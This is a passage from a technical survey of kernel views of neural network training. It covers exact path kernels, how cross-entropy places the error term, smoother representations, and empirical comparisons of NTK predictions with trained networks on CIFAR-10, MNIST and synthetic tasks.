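The proposal by Bell and colleagues, the exact path kernel, starts from the steps that training really takes. At step s, gradient descent computes the gradients on the training examples at the current parameters θ_s and moves the parameters in a straight line to θ_(s+1). Let θ_s(t) be the point a fraction t of the way along this line, and g_(i,s) the loss derivative at x_i at the start of the step. The change in the output at a new input x is then exactly

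f_(s+1)(x) − f_s(x) = −η Σ_i g_(i,s) · [∫ ∇f(x; θ_s(t)) dt] · ∇f(x_i; θ_s),

with t running from 0 to 1. The gradient at x varies along the line, so the formula averages it. The training gradients must stay at their initial values, because those values determined the direction of the step. Nothing here requires the step to be small.

In the network f(x) = u · w · x, starting at u = w = 1 with label 4 at x_1 = 1, a step with η = 0.1 moves both parameters to 1.3. The output at 1 rises from 1 to 1.69. There are three ways to compute this rise from gradients:

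| Gradient at the new input | Gradient at the training input | Kernel value | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | Fixed at the start | 2 | 0.60 |
| Averaged along the step | Fixed at the start | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Varying along the step | Varying along the step | 2.66 | 0.80 |

Only the middle row is exact, but it treats the two inputs differently, so the function is not symmetric in general. Bell and colleagues solve this by duplicating the input space, with a hidden tag marking each input as "training" or "test". The feature map gives a training input its gradient at θ_s and a test input its gradient at θ_s(t). The kernel for the step is the inner product of these features, integrated over t. It is symmetric and positive semi-definite on tagged inputs.

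The drawback is that an input's similarity with itself depends on how each copy is tagged. In the example, the number 1 has a similarity of 2 with itself if both copies have the training tag, 2.66 if both have the test tag, and 2.30 if the tags differ. Bell and colleagues note that the kernel may also be discontinuous, and that the size of the jump measures how far a real step departs from gradient flow.

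Adding up all the steps gives

f(x) = b + Σ_s Σ_i a_(i,s) K_s(x, x_i), with a_(i,s) = −η g_(i,s).

The bias b is the initial output, which must be the same for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting all weights in the last layer to zero, so that a classifier with ten classes starts with a probability of 0.1 for each. The weights on the training examples don't depend on the input x, but each training step has its own kernel and weights. The trained network is therefore a sum of kernel machines, which Bell and colleagues call an ensemble.

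The ensemble reduces to a single kernel machine if each example's loss derivative is the same at every step, because one can then take the weight a_i out of the sum over steps, and the sum of the K_s is itself a kernel. Bell and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and leave open whether others are. It would also be enough for all the loss derivatives to shrink by the same factor from step to step, since that factor could go into K_s. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) keeps the steps separate to gain generality, so its representation is "no longer strictly a kernel".

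The tags could make even the constant derivative unnecessary. Suppose the feature map multiplies each training copy's gradient by that example's loss derivative at each step. The inner product, summed over steps, is still symmetric and positive semi-definite on tagged inputs, and every weight is −η, whatever the loss. This is a finite-step version of Domingos's loss-weighted path kernel. It is symmetric only because of the tags, and its training copies also need labels. Symmetry between tagged copies is a weak property, since exchanging two ordinary inputs can still change their similarity.

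### Where the error term goes under cross-entropy

Bell and colleagues claim that cross-entropy meets the condition of a constant loss derivative, which is correct because they count the softmax and the logarithm as part of the network. The network's outputs are then log-probabilities, and the loss is minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. If the outputs are instead taken to be the logits, the derivative for the correct class is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of that class, and it shrinks towards zero as the network learns.

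Take a two-class classifier with a single logit z and an example of class 1 that the network already gives a probability of p = 0.95:

| Output of the network | Loss derivative | Gradient of the output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | −1/p = −1.053 | p(1 − p) ∇z = 0.0475 ∇z | −0.05 ∇z |
| Logit z | p − 1 = −0.05 | ∇z | −0.05 ∇z |
| Log-probability log p | −1 | (1 − p) ∇z = 0.05 ∇z | −0.05 ∇z |

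The product is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, so it cannot depend on where one draws the line between network and loss. Choosing log-probabilities makes the weight constant by moving the error term 1 − p into the gradient, and so into the kernel. For two inputs of class 1, the kernel becomes

(1 − p(x)) · (1 − p(x′)) · Θ_z(x, x′),

where Θ_z is the tangent kernel of the logit. If the probabilities of both inputs rise from 0.5 to 0.95, this kernel shrinks by a factor of 100 even if Θ_z stays fixed. An example's influence still declines as the network learns it, although its weight does not. Bell and colleagues themselves point out that their argument fails if the log-softmax belongs to the loss instead of the network.

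One could do the same with any loss by treating the loss itself as the network's output, since the derivative of the loss with respect to itself is always 1. The kernel would then compare gradients of the loss on both examples, as the loss path kernel does, and computing the output at a new input would require a label. With cross-entropy, one can try every label because there are finitely many. The log-probability of class k is minus the loss the input would have if its label were k. With the squared loss, the label could be any real number, so no finite list of outputs covers every case.

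### Why the kernel needs class labels

A training example of class y raises its own log-probability of y, and this also affects the log-probabilities of every class at other inputs. Its contribution to the log-probability of class k at x, for a small step, is

η ∇log p_k(x) · ∇log p_y(x_i).

The kernel depends on both k and y, so it compares two input-class pairs, (x, k) and (x_i, y). With two classes and one logit, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)∇z for class 1 and −p∇z for class 2. An input with p = 0.5 has a similarity with itself of 0.25 Θ_z(x, x) if the classes match and −0.25 Θ_z(x, x) if they differ, so the kernel cannot be a function of the inputs alone.

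The proof by Bell and colleagues gives each output its own kernel, with a derivative of −1 for examples of that class and 0 for all others. Taken literally, this would leave out the examples of other classes, which lower log p_k(x) as they raise the probabilities of their own classes, but the algorithm does include these effects. For every pair of inputs, it computes a matrix with a row and a column for each class, so two images of digits have 100 similarities instead of one.

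A matrix-valued kernel is equivalent to an ordinary kernel on pairs of an input and a class. With C classes and a last layer that starts at zero, the exact result can be written as

log p_k(x) = −log C + η Σ_i K((x, k), (x_i, y_i)),

where K is the sum of the kernels for all the steps, and x carries the test tag and x_i the training tag. This is a genuine kernel machine with constant weights, but only on inputs with both a class and a tag.

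The argument for a single kernel also assumes that every step uses the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch at each step, so an example has weight zero in every step whose batch excludes it. Bell and colleagues note that the ensemble formula still holds for optimisers of this type. But the weights now vary from step to step even with cross-entropy, so their argument for a single kernel no longer applies.

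### Testing the construction

Bell and colleagues first tested the exact path kernel on points from three overlapping classes in 100 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on the full dataset at each step, and approximated the integral over each step with 100 points. The kernel reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. An exact identity should give this agreement, so the result is more a check of the code and numerical integration than of the theory.

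The kernel values also reflect the error term. Some training points near the decision boundaries had slightly larger kernel values than others of their class. Bell and colleagues explain this by noting that, late in training, only points the network still gets wrong contribute to the gradient. In the logit convention, this difference would appear in the weights instead.

Bell and colleagues experimented on MNIST with a convolutional ReLU network and needed the parameters from every training step. The kernel's predictions matched the network's with 200 points per step but not with one. Using one point amounts to holding both gradients fixed at the start of the step, and the researchers identify this version with the discrete form of Domingos's path kernel. They conclude that real training steps are too large for gradient flow to describe accurately.

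The one-point version works better in an experiment by Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. Their telescoping model adds up a linear approximation of each step:

f_T(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ_s ∇f(x; θ_s) · (θ_(s+1) − θ_s).

They trained a three-layer ReLU network of width 200 to distinguish 3s from 5s, using 1,000 MNIST images and the squared loss. For small learning rates, the average difference between the model and the network on test images was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than the error of a single linearisation around the initial parameters. The error grew with the learning rate, and the optimiser AdamW needed a smaller rate than stochastic gradient descent because it takes larger steps.

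The two experiments differ in architecture, loss and number of classes, so their results do not conflict. In the two-parameter example, the one-point version underestimates a rise of 0.69 by 0.09 at η = 0.1, and a rise of 0.0609 by about 0.0009 at η = 0.01. Whether the error matters depends on the step size and on how quickly the gradients change.

Both methods need a lot of computation to be accurate. The telescoping model needs the gradient at every training and test input at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues expect to be prohibitive for very large networks without further approximations. The exact version multiplies the computation for each test input by the number of points per step, which was 200 on MNIST.

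### Networks as weighted sums of labels

A kernel machine weights similarities, but one can also group a prediction by training labels:

f(x) = Σ_i s_i(x) y_i + c(x).

Statisticians call a predictor of this form a smoother when c(x) is zero. The form is less restrictive than a kernel machine and avoids Domingos's difficulty because its weights s_i(x) are meant to depend on x. The smoother is linear if the s_i do not depend on the labels, and nonlinear otherwise.

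The earlier kernel regression on the points 0, 1 and 2 illustrates the difference. It predicted 1.5 at x = 3, to which the point at 0 contributed −0.25 through its similarity to x. Written as a smoother, the same prediction is the sum of the labels 0, 3 and 3 with weights 0, 0 and 1/2. It is therefore half of the last label, and changing the label of the point at 0 would not affect it.

Jeffares and colleagues derive such weights for networks trained with the squared loss. The loss derivative is f(x_i) − y_i, so each step adds a multiple of the labels and subtracts a multiple of the current outputs, which are themselves already weighted sums of labels. For training on the full dataset, the weights follow the recursion

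s_(t+1)(x) = s_t(x) + η Θ_t(x, X)(I − S_t),

where s_0 = 0 and the rows of the matrix S_t are the weights at the training inputs X. The term c(x) comes from the initial output and disappears if the network starts at zero everywhere. The recursion treats each step as linear in the parameters, so it has the same error as the telescoping model.

The formula looks linear in the labels, but its tangent kernels depend on them. In the network f(x) = u · w · x with η = 0.1, the weight on the label at x_1 = 1 is 0.2 after one step, whatever the label. After two steps it is 0.47 if the label is 4 and 0.72 if the label is 9, because the larger label makes the kernel grow faster. With label 4, the smoother formula predicts an output of 2.41 after two steps, while the network's actual output is 2.56.

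The smoother weights can be used to measure the complexity of a particular trained network. Jeffares and colleagues compute the "effective parameters" used on a set of inputs by averaging the squared length of s(x) over the set and multiplying by the number of training examples. In the three-point regression, this number is 3 at the training inputs, where each prediction copies one label, and 0.75 at x = 3.

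Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, extend the recursion to momentum and cross-entropy. They treat the probability as the network's output. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, the loss derivative is

(p_i − y_i) / (p_i(1 − p_i)),

which is again an error, now multiplied by a factor that depends on the current prediction. They absorb this factor into the kernel. It cancels the slope of the softmax at the training input, which leaves p(x)(1 − p(x)) Θ_z(x, x_i). The function is asymmetric: between inputs with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, it is 0.25 Θ_z in one order and 0.0475 Θ_z in the other. Because the probabilities depend on the labels, a cross-entropy classifier is a nonlinear smoother even if its logit kernel never changes.

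Allerbo and Schön prove that the gap between the smoother and the network is at most a constant times the learning rate. The gap is zero if the modified kernel stays constant, as in kernel regression by gradient descent.

They also tested how much the smoother weights depend on the real labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer on random labels, computed the smoother weights during training, and then applied those weights to the real labels. With 500 training images, the median accuracy on MNIST was 75%, compared with 82% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 33%, compared with 32% for ordinary training. Ordinary training set aside a fifth of its images to decide when to stop, which may have lowered its accuracy. In these small experiments, weights computed without the real labels could be nearly as useful, but a network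 has little opportunity to learn good features from 500 images.

### The constructions compared

The table treats the bias separately from the weights. Every construction needs a constant initial output, or an extra term that depends on x.

| Construction | Symmetric? | Weights independent of the new input? | Exact for finite steps? | Where the loss sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path kernel | Yes | No | No | In the weights, as an average over training |
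| Loss-weighted path kernel | No | Yes, all −1 | No | In the kernel |
| Version by Chen and colleagues | Only if the size of each loss derivative is constant | Yes, 1 or −1 | No | Sign in the weights, size in the kernel |
| Exact path kernel, ensemble | Yes, on tagged inputs | Yes, but different at each step | Yes | In the weights of each step |
| Exact path kernel, single kernel for cross-entropy | Yes, on tagged pairs of input and class | Yes | Yes, with the full dataset at each step | In the gradients of the log-probabilities |
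| Smoother, squared loss | Not in general | No | No, unless the kernel is constant | In the recursion for the label weights |
| Smoother, cross-entropy | No | No | No, unless the modified kernel is constant | In the recursion and in a factor on the kernel |

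## How well do fixed kernels predict what real networks learn?

The exact constructions need a record of the whole training run, so they can describe a network only after training. A fixed kernel is available before training and predicts what the network would learn if its kernel never changed. It can be the infinite-width NTK or the finite network's tangent kernel at its random initialization. In comparisons with real networks, these predictions often correctly identify which tasks are harder. They are less reliable about accuracy, and in several image experiments the network's accuracy advantage over its kernel grew as the training set got larger.

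### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Before 2019, researchers thought it infeasible to compute the exact kernel of a convolutional network with pooling on a dataset as large as CIFAR-10. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave an algorithm for it. With pooling, the algorithm compares every position in one image with every position in the other for each pair of images, so the number of steps grows as n²P²Q²L for n images of P × Q pixels and a network with L layers. For 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, this is about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ steps per layer, up to a constant factor.

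They compared these kernels with networks of 1,024 channels per layer. One version of each network had global average pooling, which averages every feature over the whole image before the last layer, and the other did not. To keep the comparison fair, they left out data augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling activations during training). Both sides used the squared loss, with a label of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the other nine, although image classifiers normally train on cross-entropy. The test accuracies were:

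| Layers | Network, no pooling | Its NTK | Network with pooling | Its NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43%, about 10 points above the previous record for a kernel fixed without training data, but still 5.5 points below the network with the same architecture. Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits that NTK-based theories cannot fully explain.

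The kernels were more accurate than the networks in four of the ten comparisons, all with shallow networks. They also correctly predicted that pooling helps at every depth. But they got the effect of depth wrong for networks without pooling. The most accurate of these networks had 21 layers, and its kernel was the least accurate in the group. This weakens Arora and colleagues' suggestion of choosing between architectures by computing each kernel on a small sample. On 2,000 images, the kernels again showed the benefit of pooling, but without pooling the 6-layer kernel was more accurate than the 21-layer one.

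### Does a very wide network match its kernel?

Arora and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide ReLU network, trained to convergence with the squared loss, makes nearly the same prediction as kernel regression with the NTK. Unlike earlier results, their theorem gives a finite width that is sufficient. This width grows polynomially with the number of training examples and with 1/λ_0, where λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK's Gram matrix. The theorem also requires the network's output to be multiplied by a small constant, so that the random initial output hardly affects the final prediction.

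Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested this equivalence on a regression problem. They drew 1,000 inputs of length 1 in 15 dimensions and generated the labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance was itself an NTK. Two thirds of the data served for training. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 10,000 ReLU neurons and trained with the squared loss at a learning rate of 0.002, for 3,000 and 6,000 passes through the data. The table gives the average root-mean-square error over 50 trials:

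| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK, three versions | 0.063 to 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.084 |
| Gaussian-process kernel of the untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

A Laplacian kernel, which is not derived from a neural network, had an error of 0.104. Liu, Tai and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

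The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. The NTK had an advantage because it was used to generate the labels, though this alone would not explain why the networks disagreed with it. The paper does not report the networks' training error or the use of a small output multiplier. Training error matters because gradient descent learns patterns with small eigenvalues slowly, so a network that had not finished training could do worse than kernel regression even if its kernel never changed. Repeating the test at several widths would also show whether the gap shrinks as the theorem predicts.

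Regression with the Gaussian-process kernel uses the training labels and corresponds to a wide network that trains only its output weights. Such a network can learn a smooth function well. Liu, Tai and colleagues misunderstand this in another objection, where they argue that the kernel should do worse than the NTK because it describes a network that has learned nothing.

### How the error falls with more data

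Accuracy depends on the size of the training set, and the ranking of two methods can change as the set grows. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) instead compares how quickly methods improve with more data. On many tasks, test error falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples, so a larger β means faster improvement.

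The two tasks were to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10, and to tell odd from even digits in SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. The networks were convolutional, with 64 channels in the first layer. The networks and kernels were all trained on the squared loss with labels of 1 and −1, so these exponents do not describe ordinary cross-entropy training.

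| Model | β, dogs and horses | β, house numbers | Extra data needed to halve the error on dogs and horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 0.28 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 0.22 | 26 times as much |
| Tangent kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 0.19 | 42 times as much |

The last column follows from the exponents, leaving out a small offset in the fitted curves that allows for an error floor. It shows why a modest difference in β matters. With enough data, the network's error falls below its kernel's, even if it is higher at first.

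The network kept its advantage when its width and training method changed. Its exponent on dogs and horses was still about 0.28 with 16 or 1,024 channels. It was 0.294 when every step used the full dataset, and 0.310 without momentum. Adding the second-order Taylor term to the linearised network did not recover the network's exponent, so a fixed quadratic correction is not enough to close the gap.

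With 4,000 training images of dogs and horses, the network's error first fell as the width increased, then rose towards the higher error of the infinite-width NTK. The rise was clearer on the house numbers, where a smaller training set of 1,000 images made it possible to test up to 4,096 channels. The networks had to approach the NTK eventually because they used the 1/√n scaling. The error of the tangent kernel at initialisation, by contrast, kept falling towards that of the NTK.

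The learning rate had a larger effect:

| Learning rate compared with the main experiment | Network's β on dogs and horses |
|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 0.333 |
| The same | 0.307 |
| 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |

At the lowest learning rate, the network's exponent was slightly below the infinite-width NTK's 0.213. Much of the network's advantage on this task therefore seems to come from large training steps, which gradient flow leaves out. Vyas and colleagues could not determine whether the advantage would vanish with infinitely small steps, because training at lower rates took too long. On a simpler synthetic task, they could lower the rate until the results stopped changing. The network still beat both kernels on that task, and higher learning rates increased its lead.

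### Predicting which tasks are hard

A kernel that gives the wrong accuracy may still rank tasks correctly. Its own ranking comes from its eigenfunctions, which are functions φ that satisfy

E[K(x, x′) φ(x′)] = λ φ(x),

where the average is over inputs x′ from the data distribution. They extend the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix from a finite training set to all inputs. Kernel regression learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues λ from fewer examples. For any other target f, the alignment

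α(f) = E[f(x) K(x, x′) f(x′)]

measures how strongly the target overlaps with the eigenfunctions that have large eigenvalues. If φ has a mean square of 1, its alignment is just its eigenvalue.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested whether tasks that are harder for a network's kernel are also harder for the network. For each task, they labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of a different eigenfunction of the network's initial tangent kernel, so that the tasks were increasingly difficult for the kernel. They trained a small fully connected network, the convolutional network LeNet and the deeper ResNet18, along with a linearised version of each. They used the logistic loss throughout, so the results cover cross-entropy.

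The networks' accuracy fell along the series, as did that of the linearised models. On later tasks, the networks also took more steps to fit the labels and moved farther from their initial parameters. But the linearised models were considerably more accurate than the networks. The tasks favour the linearised models because the labels come from the kernel's eigenfunctions. Even so, the experiment shows that a network's ability to change its kernel can be a disadvantage. On handwritten digits, LeNet was less accurate than its linearisation on some tasks and more accurate on others, with the change at about the 500th eigenfunction.

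The result was reversed in another series of tasks, where the classes differed only along one direction in the input space. A formula based on the kernel predicted which directions would be easy for a convolutional network to learn. The order of difficulty matched the prediction, but the networks were far more accurate than the linearised models. In both series, the kernel predicted the order of difficulty but not which model would do better.

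When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes, the networks' advantage appeared mostly on larger training sets. Their explanation is that a network can fit a small dataset without moving far from its initial parameters, so the linear approximation stays accurate. This could also explain why earlier work found NTK methods competitive on small datasets. But Vyas and colleagues found the network ahead on the house numbers even with little data, so the pattern is not general. In the ResNet18 comparison, linearising the network also effectively switched off its batch normalisation, so the two models differed in more than whether the kernel could change.

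### A kernel theory of in-context learning

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, apply the same idea to a simple version of in-context learning, a task associated with language models. In-context learning means inferring a rule from examples in the input without changing the parameters. Here, each input contains L pairs (x_i, y_i) followed by a new x. Each y_i is β · x_i plus noise, with the same hidden vector β, which has d entries, used throughout the input. The model has to output β · x. Training uses a fixed pool of vectors β, and the test is whether the model can handle a β from outside the pool.

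The best strategy for the training objective is to memorise the pool of vectors, check how well each one fits the pairs in the input, and average their predictions, weighted by fit. For a new β, the better strategy is ridge regression on the pairs, which doesn't use the pool. Models often learn ridge regression, which is puzzling because memorisation does better on the training objective.

Turnbull and Simon explain this with the eigenfunctions of a fixed kernel. For the kernels they study, simple polynomials of the input have larger eigenvalues than complicated ones, so kernel regression learns them from fewer examples. The order is as follows:

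| Part of the solution | What the model can do once it has learned this part |
|---|---|
| Degree 1 | Predict with the average β of the pool |
| Degree 3, mainly (Σ_i y_i x_i) · x | Approximate ridge regression, so it can handle a new β |
| Higher degrees | Recognise the particular vectors in the pool |

When there are many pairs, the sum Σ_i y_i x_i points roughly along β, so the degree-3 part works for any β. Learning it takes about L²d²/2 training inputs, or roughly 600 for L = 7 and d = 5. With more data, the kernel adds the higher-degree parts, and its error on new vectors rises again. Kernel regression matched the predicted errors up to 50,000 training inputs. Memorisation needed far more inputs, so Turnbull and Simon checked that stage with lazily trained random-feature networks, where it began after about ten million.

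They also tested the theory's prediction that memorisation relies on the pool's differences from a Gaussian distribution, using transformers, whose kernels can change. They trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 vectors that had the same mean and covariance but differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, a measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Transformers trained on an ordinary random pool started to memorise first. Those trained on a pool with the fourth cumulant reduced to 30% started later, and those trained on a pool with the cumulant at zero kept generalising throughout training.

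This is good evidence that a fixed-kernel theory can predict the order in which a feature-learning network learns parts of a solution. It does not show that a fixed kernel learns as efficiently as the network, and Turnbull and Simon say that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. Their results also concern a linear rule with Gaussian inputs and the squared loss, a much simpler setting than natural language.

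### A target that no fixed kernel learns quickly

For some tasks, a network provably needs far fewer examples than any fixed kernel. In one such task, each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the number at one position, which is the same for every input, and the learner has to find that position.

In a kernel machine trained on n examples, the labels and the loss affect only the weights a_i and the constant b. The predictor must therefore lie in a space spanned by a constant and the n functions K(x, x_i), which depend only on the training inputs. The d possible targets are mutually orthogonal, because two different coordinates have an average product of zero. They also have a mean of zero, so the constant does not help. By Bessel's inequality, a space with n useful dimensions can capture a total of at most n from d orthogonal functions of length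 1. Averaged over the possible targets, the squared error on new inputs is therefore at least

1 − n/d.

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With d = 1,000 and n = 100, even the best fixed kernel has an average error of at least 0.9. Changing the loss cannot lower this bound, because it can only change the a_i. If the kernel treats all coordinates alike, as the NTK of a fully connected network does, every position is equally hard to find, so the bound applies to each position as well as to the average.

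Now consider the network

f(x) = Σ_j (u_j² − v_j²) x_(j),

where x_(j) is the jth number in the input and all the u_j and v_j start at a small value ε. Write w_j for u_j² − v_j², and suppose the label is x_(1). Under gradient flow on the average squared loss,

du_j/dt = 2 g_j u_j and dv_j/dt = −2 g_j v_j,

where g_j is the average over the training examples of x_(j) times the remaining error, label minus output. Each parameter grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by how well its coordinate matches the error.

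The outputs are zero at the start, so g_j equals c_j, the correlation between x_(j) and the label on the training set. This is exactly 1 for the correct coordinate. For the others it differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 0.1 with 100 examples, and with a probability above 99% all 999 of them are below 0.5 in size. As w_1 grows, the error shrinks to (1 − w_1) x_(1), which slows all the coordinates by the same factor. So when u_1² has grown from ε² to 1, any other weight has reached a size of at most about

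ε^(2(1 − |c_j|)).

With ε = 0.0001, this is less than 0.0001 for every wrong coordinate. Together, the wrong coordinates contribute at most about 0.00001 to the squared error on new inputs, while the fixed kernel's error is at least 0.9.

The difference increases with the number of coordinates. For d = 1,000,000, about 150 examples are enough to keep all the chance correlations below 0.5 with 99% probability, so the network can find the right coordinate if ε is small enough. A fixed kernel needs at least 500,000 examples to reduce its average error to 0.5.

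The network succeeds because its kernel changes. Its tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = 4 Σ_j (u_j² + v_j²) x_(j) x′_(j).

At the start, the kernel weights all coordinates equally. By the end, it is close to 4 x_(1) x′_(1), so two inputs are similar if they agree in the coordinate that matters. If ε is large, such as 10, training becomes lazy and the kernel keeps weighting all coordinates equally. The same network trained on the same 100 examples then has an error of about 0.9 and gets the sign right on only about 63% of new inputs.

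The lower bound becomes much stronger if the label is a sparse parity, meaning a product of k coordinates. Products over different sets of coordinates are also orthogonal, so the number of possible sets replaces d in the bound. With 1,000 coordinates and k = 3, there are about 166 million sets. The small network above cannot represent such products, and they are also harder for deeper networks to learn because no single coordinate correlates with the label. The synthetic task from Vyas and colleagues, on which a network with three hidden layers kept its advantage over both kernels at very low learning rates, was a noisy sparse parity with 30 coordinates and k = 2. As they point out, the proven gaps between networks and NTKs concern synthetic data, so the proofs do not establish how much of the gap on photographs has the same cause.

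### Why a fixed kernel cannot transfer what it learns

Features that help with one task can also help with a related one. Suppose the network above has learned x_(1), and the new label is 3x_(1). The tangent kernel now depends almost entirely on the first coordinate, so one new example is enough to learn the new label. Training on it raises u_1² from 1 to 3 and multiplies the weight on every other coordinate by at most about 3, so those weights stay negligible.

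A model with a fixed kernel starts the new task with the function it learned on the old one, but the kernel's similarities between inputs have not changed. With the kernel x · x′ and 1,000 coordinates, training on one example of the new task changes the weight on the first coordinate by only 0.002, when it needs to rise by 2. The weights on the other 999 coordinates change by the same amount, because the kernel does not depend on which coordinate mattered in the old task. Practitioners commonly train a network on a large dataset and then adapt it to a smaller one, and a kernel fixed at initialisation cannot account for the benefit of doing so.

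### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

Infinite width does not by itself prevent feature learning. In the mean-field limit, which came up earlier as the alternative to lazy training, the kernel keeps changing however wide the network is. The earlier network with one hidden layer shows why:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i v_i σ(w_i x),

where each v_i is fixed at 1 or −1. Replace 1/√m with 1/m, and multiply the learning rate by m to compensate for the smaller gradients. Each weight then moves at the rate

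dw_i/dt = −v_i Σ_j g_j σ′(w_i x_j) x_j,

where g_j is once again the loss derivative at training input x_j. The width m has dropped out, so the movement of each weight no longer shrinks as the network widens. The kernel that governs the output, including the higher learning rate, is

(x x′/m) Σ_i σ′(w_i x) σ′(w_i x′).

This is still an average over neurons, and it changes because the neurons change. In the limit, the distribution of the neurons' weights can describe the network, and this distribution changes during training.

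Vyas and colleagues cite several proofs that infinitely wide networks can learn features if their initialisation is small enough, including one by Yang and Hu (2021) in *Tensor Programs IV*. A very wide network therefore need not behave like a kernel machine. Vyas and colleagues found great width harmful under a scaling whose limit is the NTK, so their finding may not apply to all very wide networks. They chose this scaling because they consider feature learning in ordinary networks to be an effect of finite width, not of a small initialisation.

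The feature-learning limits are harder to use for prediction than the NTK, which one can compute before training. In the mean-field limit, the loss derivatives g_j help determine how the weights move, so the kernel depends on the labels and the loss, and one has to follow training to find it.

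## How much does the learned kernel change with the loss?

Researchers who measured the tangent kernel during training found that it changes fastest in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). It is less clear how much this result depends on the loss, because researchers who compared several losses studied the network's internal activations rather than its tangent kernel.

### Measuring the similarity of two kernels

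Kernel alignment measures how similar two kernels are on a given set of inputs. If G and H are their Gram matrices, the alignment is

A(G, H) = Σ_i Σ_j G_ij H_ij / (√(Σ_i Σ_j G_ij²) · √(Σ_i Σ_j H_ij²)).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when they are flattened into vectors. It equals 1 if the kernels are proportional, and it cannot be negative because both matrices are positive semi-definite. Multiplying either kernel by a positive constant does not change the cosine, which matters because training with cross-entropy can keep increasing the kernel's scale.

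The same formula measures how well a kernel fits a task. For labels of 1 and −1, the ideal similarity is 1 within a class and −1 between classes, which is H_ij = y_i y_j. Suppose three inputs have the labels 1, 1 and −1, and training changes their similarities as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Each input with itself | 1 | 1 |
| The two inputs of the same class | 0.5 | 0.8 |
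| Inputs of different classes | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Alignment with the labels | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The alignment between the two kernels is 0.76.

Alignment also depends on the inputs used to compute it. For the network f(x) = a (w · x) from earlier, the final kernels under the squared and logistic losses have an alignment of 0.84 on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the two training inputs it is 0.9999, so comparing the kernels only on the training set would miss almost all of the difference.

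### When the kernel changes

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet20, a convolutional network, over 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It measured how far the kernel moved every 0.4 epochs, using one minus the alignment as the distance. The kernel moved quickly for the first two or three epochs, then slowly and steadily. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so the usual lowering of the learning rate late in training does not explain the slowdown.

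Fort and colleagues tested when the kernel becomes useful by training the network normally up to some epoch, linearising it there, and training only the linearised model from then on. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the initial kernel's. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched the fully trained network. These errors are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers stopped each linearised run when its test error was lowest.

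They also copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies with different random batches. The earlier in training they made the copies, the more the final kernels differed. Two runs with the same loss can therefore end with different kernels, and a comparison between losses has to account for this variation.

Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, studied the tangent kernel at the end of training, which he named the after kernel. He trained small networks to separate two classes of handwritten digits, or cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. At several points during training, he trained a hard-margin SVM with the network's current tangent kernel. For fully connected networks on digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs, the SVM's test error fell sharply within a few epochs of network training. On digits, the convolutional network's kernel was already good at initialization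 and improved little.

For much of training, the SVM was more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel. The network eventually caught up, as one would expect from Lyu and Li's theorem on margins. But in another experiment, Long trained networks to separate 3s from 8s until the training loss was at most 0.01. The SVM was still more accurate, so the network was not yet the maximum-margin classifier of its own after kernel.

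Long also measured what the kernel responds to by swapping the top left and bottom right quarters of each image, which keeps most local detail but destroys overall shape. In the convolutional networks, the kernel similarity between the original and altered images fell during training, so the kernel came to depend more on overall shape. In fully connected networks, the similarity jumped after one epoch and then declined, but stayed above its initial value.

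The learning rate affects the kernel too. Long found that higher rates produced kernels with lower SVM test error, even when he trained every network to the same loss. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports a similar effect under the squared loss. In four-layer networks trained from the same initial parameters on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images to roughly the same loss, higher learning rates increased the kernel's alignment with the labels more.

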